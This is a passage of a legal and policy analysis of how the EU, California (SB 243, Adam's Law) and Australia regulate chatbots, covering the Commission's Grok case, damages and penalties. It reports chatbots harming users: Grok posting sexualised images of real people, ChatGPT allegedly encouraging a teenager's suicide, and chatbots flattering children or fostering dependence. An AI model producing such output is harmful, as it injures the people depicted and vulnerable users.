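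The Next Web suggests that the Commission avoided calling ChatGPT a platform partly because the label would have given OpenAI this exemption from liability. That danger seems smaller than the article suggests, because the exemption depends on who provided a particular piece of information, and the label would not have turned ChatGPT's replies into users' content. Even without the exemption, a provider is liable only if an injured person shows that it broke some other law, such as a national rule on defamation or negligence. A provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies whether or not it has the exemption.

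### The Commission's case against X over Grok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026, after Grok had posted sexualised pictures of real people on the network. X is a very large online platform, so the Commission didn't have to decide what kind of service a chatbot is. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it suspects two failures:

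- X did not properly assess and reduce the risks of building Grok into the network, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to wellbeing.
- X did not send the Commission a risk assessment for Grok's features before launching them.

On the same day, the Commission extended an older case about how X recommends posts.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If her account is right, the Commission may find it easier to prove from documents that X skipped an assessment than to prove that Grok's filters were inadequate, which requires a judgment about what would have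 been reasonable.

The case has had few public developments since then. The Commission's November list showed no preliminary findings on Grok, and on 3 December Vergnolle described the investigation as still awaiting an outcome. The list records that the Commission accepted an action plan from X in July, but this appears to follow a separate €120 million fine in December 2025 for breaches involving X's advertising archive and other matters.

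The Commission would next issue preliminary findings. X could then examine the file and reply before the Commission made a decision. The Act sets no deadline for that decision. The Commission took 19 months from opening proceedings against the shopping platform Temu to fining it, and a similar pace would put a Grok decision in late August 2027.

### Fines and other remedies

A fine can reach 6% of the provider's total worldwide annual turnover. The amount must reflect the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platforms Temu and AliExpress €200 million and €550 million respectively, but it had not yet fined anyone over a chatbot's output.

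National regulators supervise services that the Commission hasn't designated, and the same 6% ceiling on fines applies. Users can complain to these regulators, although PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator acted on only 1.3% of complaints in its first year. Article 54 also lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach, but a user of chatbot A has no claim under it if the provider had no relevant duty.

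### The AI Act's ban on sexual deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both bans. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), they cover dedicated "nudifiers" and also general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, and large companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first ban concerns "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", so it may not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made.

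## California and Australia: rules written for chatbots

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has regulated chatbots that can act as companions, even if users cannot share the replies and the chatbot does not search the web. In September 2026 California added a second statute, Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for children and takes effect in stages from 2027. Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes, which name the kinds of material that services must keep from children.

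### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The statute applies to any provider (an "operator") that makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. It has no size threshold, so a small startup has the same duties as OpenAI.

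The definition excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, a company's own operations, technical assistance or certain research and productivity work
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

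Chatbot A, the companion app that British and EU law barely touch, fits the definition exactly.

Chatbot B, the general assistant, probably fits the definition too. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it doesn't matter that B's provider never advertised it as a friend. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the definition probably captures some general-purpose chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its legislative analysis *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples because they can use emotional language and recall earlier chats. B's provider could point to the exclusion for productivity tools, but that exclusion covers bots used "only" for such work, so it would not cover a homework helper that also comforts a lonely student.

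Chatbot C is probably not a companion if it only turns requests into pictures. If it also chats and remembers its users, it looks more like B. Even then, SB 243 has no rule to stop it from undressing an adult in a photograph.

### What the provider must do

Four duties apply whatever the user's age.

1. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the provider must give clear notice that it is artificial.
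2. The provider must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and publish details of it online. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. A chatbot without a protocol may not talk to users at all.
3. The provider must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
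4. From 1 July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the provider's protocols, without personal information about users.

The statute sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. If a chatbot encourages self-harm once despite a serious effort to prevent it, the provider can argue that it complied because it maintained a protocol. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that the statute requires providers to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods" but doesn't define the term. The think tank also warns that detecting a crisis may require companies to analyse and keep very sensitive conversations.

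SB 243 adds three duties when the provider knows a user is a minor. The provider must tell the child that the chatbot is AI. During a continuing conversation, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the child to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Sexual role-play in text seems to be allowed as long as the chatbot doesn't directly tell the child to engage in such conduct.

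The word "knows" leaves out many children, because SB 243 doesn't require age checks or cover providers that should know a user is a minor but don't. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date gets only an adult's protections. If she later mentions her eighth-grade teacher, it is unclear whether the provider "knows" her age, since a computer has processed the message but perhaps no employee has read it. This will matter less from 2027, when another California law will require phones and app stores to send apps a signal of the user's age bracket. A developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age bracket, according to Eichen and Leong.

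SB 243 has no rule on hateful or violent output. A companion chatbot could praise the Nazis to a teenager, or describe a massacre approvingly, without its provider breaching the statute.

### What a lawsuit could recover

SB 243 relies on a private right of action, which lets injured people sue, and gives no regulator the power to fine a provider. Someone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can ask for a court order, legal fees, and damages equal to their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

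Suppose a provider knows that a user is 15 and lets her chat for seven hours without a reminder. Reminders were due by the third hour and the sixth, so the provider missed two. If each is a violation, she would recover at least $2,000. If therapy for the harm cost her $6,000, she would recover that amount instead.

The statute doesn't define a violation, so the provider could argue that one faulty conversation counts as a single violation, worth $1,000. The girl would also have to show that the missing reminders caused her some real harm, because a missed notice alone probably isn't enough. A lost night's sleep might count, but the provider would argue that she would have dismissed the reminders and kept chatting.

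How violations are counted matters much more when a fault affects many users. If a chatbot failed to give 10,000 children two reminders each and all could prove injury, the minimum damages would be $20 million counting every missed reminder, or $10 million counting each child once. No court seems to have decided which method is right, and there appear to be no reported lawsuits based on SB 243 so far. Families have sued chatbot companies under older law, such as product liability law, and SB 243 leaves those claims intact.

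### What lawmakers took out of SB 243

Earlier drafts went further. One required audits by outside experts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Another targeted the rewards companion apps use to keep people talking, such as special messages, new storylines and unlockable personalities. AI News' *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025) reports that lawmakers removed the provision on rewards, along with a duty to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide.

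Senator Josh Becker, one of the bill's authors, defended the changes, saying that the new version avoided demands that were technically impossible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing". That is a fair objection to some reporting rules, but the deleted count would have been useful. The annual report will show how often a chatbot referred people to a hotline. A high number could mean that the chatbot detects distress well or that many distressed people use it, but the number doesn't measure how often the chatbot made things worse.

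Lawmakers also passed a stricter bill in 2025, AB 1064. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. His concern was reasonable, because hardly any provider could prove that its chatbot would never say something dangerous.

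### Adam's Law

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in early 2026 to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's loopholes and to a company helping to write its own rules, and the two sponsors halted the effort. Lawmakers used the measure as a starting point for SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him.

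The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. A provider must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those protections include limits on chatting time that only a parent can change. A provider that skipped age checks would have to cut adults off after an hour too, so most will surely check. Under the state's proposed standard, according to Eichen and Leong, providers could use methods such as facial age estimation and government identification, but could not rely on a user's own statement of age.

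| | SB 243 in 2026 | Adam's Law from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Long chats with minors | a reminder every three hours | by default, one hour per session and two hours per day |
| Sexual output to minors | explicit images and direct urging | obscene material, sexual deepfakes and simulated romance |
| Violent output to minors | no rule | must not encourage a child to harm others |
| Hateful output to minors | no rule | no specific rule |
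| What an injured child can recover | actual damages or $1,000 per violation | actual damages only |
| Civil penalties for the state to seek | none in the statute | up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional |

The rules on output require "reasonable measures" rather than perfect results. They also cover chatbots that encourage eating disorders, claim to be conscious, flatter a child excessively or encourage a child to rely on them for emotional support. These rules come closer than any in SB 243 to addressing replies that cause harm only as they accumulate over months.

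Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a provider that allows children to use it must assess the risks to them and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An outside auditor must check the provider's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes this as the only American companion-chatbot law that requires both risk assessments and audits. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, which would exempt most startups that make apps like chatbot A until then.

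Under Adam's Law, by contrast, the provider would have broken both the session and daily limits by allowing the seven-hour chat. The girl could recover only if she had suffered actual harm, and emotional harm would have to amount to "serious emotional distress". A public prosecutor could seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation without proving that she was hurt. One violation for each of 10,000 children could cost the provider $50 million, so the state is a greater threat to providers than families are.

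Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It deletes SB 243's three duties for known minors and sets no later date for this, but most of the replacements do not start until 1 July. For those six months, neither statute appears to require break reminders for children or measures to stop chatbots from showing them sexual images. SB 243's suicide protocol and its other general duties continue throughout.

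Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both laws, also proposed a tighter sexual-content rule in SB 300. It would have required providers to "prevent" explicit text and images for known minors, rather than only take reasonable measures against explicit images. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) records that the Assembly moved the bill to its inactive file on 30 August.

### What industry and child-safety groups wanted

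Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft of SB 1119 as too prescriptive and costly. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that startups would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Lawmakers conceded a good deal in the final text. They required audits every two years instead of every year, exempted smaller companies for several years, and dropped punitive damages and a plan to give researchers access to audit data.

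OpenAI, which had opposed state AI laws a year earlier, took part in the negotiations and endorsed the result. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were also involved, and that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't admit users under 18. But the exemption is only partial, since a provider that bars children still has to carry out the age checks and publish a description of how it does so.

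Children Now and Encode, two advocacy groups, supported the draft but wanted it stronger. A teachers' union asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children. The final law bans simulated romance and claims of a special bond, but a chatbot may still act as a child's friend. It will be hard to distinguish friendship from encouraging "reliance" on the chatbot for emotional support, and providers will probably argue about the distinction for years.

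### Free speech and federal law

Both statutes restrict what a chatbot may write, which raises a First Amendment question. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that a model has no free-speech rights of its own and that its replies aren't a message any human chose. It relies on the law professor Cass Sunstein and on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the decisions. In the lawsuit over the death of the teenager who grew attached to a Game of Thrones character, a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's free-speech defence and let the case proceed. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed that ruling.

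The committee isn't a neutral judge, because its chair co-authored SB 1119. The committee also concedes in its analysis that people who carefully shape a model to express their views may be speaking through it. Users also have rights, including a right to receive information. A ban on urging a child to hurt himself would probably survive these objections, but a ban on "excessive praise" is much vaguer and easier to challenge.

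The notices raise a separate problem because they force companies to say something. NetChoice, another trade group, is challenging California's mental health warnings for social media on this ground. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports NetChoice's argument that the state can't make services "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. A win for NetChoice could endanger SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The notice that a chatbot is AI looks safer because it states a plain fact about the product.

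Federal law could also override, or pre-empt, California's rules. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. A chatbot provider could invoke Section 230, but would face the same difficulty as under the EU's hosting exemption, because its own model generated the reply.

The Trump White House and some Republicans in Congress have sought a moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and slow development. Supporters of state laws reply that a moratorium without federal protections would leave children with fewer safeguards. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the same order, he told officials drafting a federal law to replace them not to propose overriding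 lawful state protections for children. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so providers still have to comply with SB 243 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

### Australia's codes

Australia's approach is closer to a content rule. Industry bodies draft codes under the Online Safety Act 2021, and the regulator, eSafety, registers and enforces them. The codes on age-restricted material have applied to chatbots since March 2026. They aim to keep children from sexually explicit material, serious violence, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but hateful output is not one of these categories.

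A provider's duties depend on the risk that its chatbot will produce such material. A companion app that offers sexually explicit conversation has to check that its users are adults, and asking them to tick a box isn't enough. Chatbot A would therefore need age checks for erotic text that the British Act doesn't cover. Chatbot B could rely more on filters if they keep the risk low. Chatbot C belongs to a social network, and Australia has required the major networks to keep out under-16s since December 2025.

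If a company breaches a code, eSafety can direct it to comply. If the company ignores the direction, it risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety can also demand information, which helps because chats are private. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

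The Australian government also wants a general duty of care, which would make online services take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. This duty could cover harms that the codes don't list, such as a child's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. The proposal is still a draft, so for now providers have to follow the codes.
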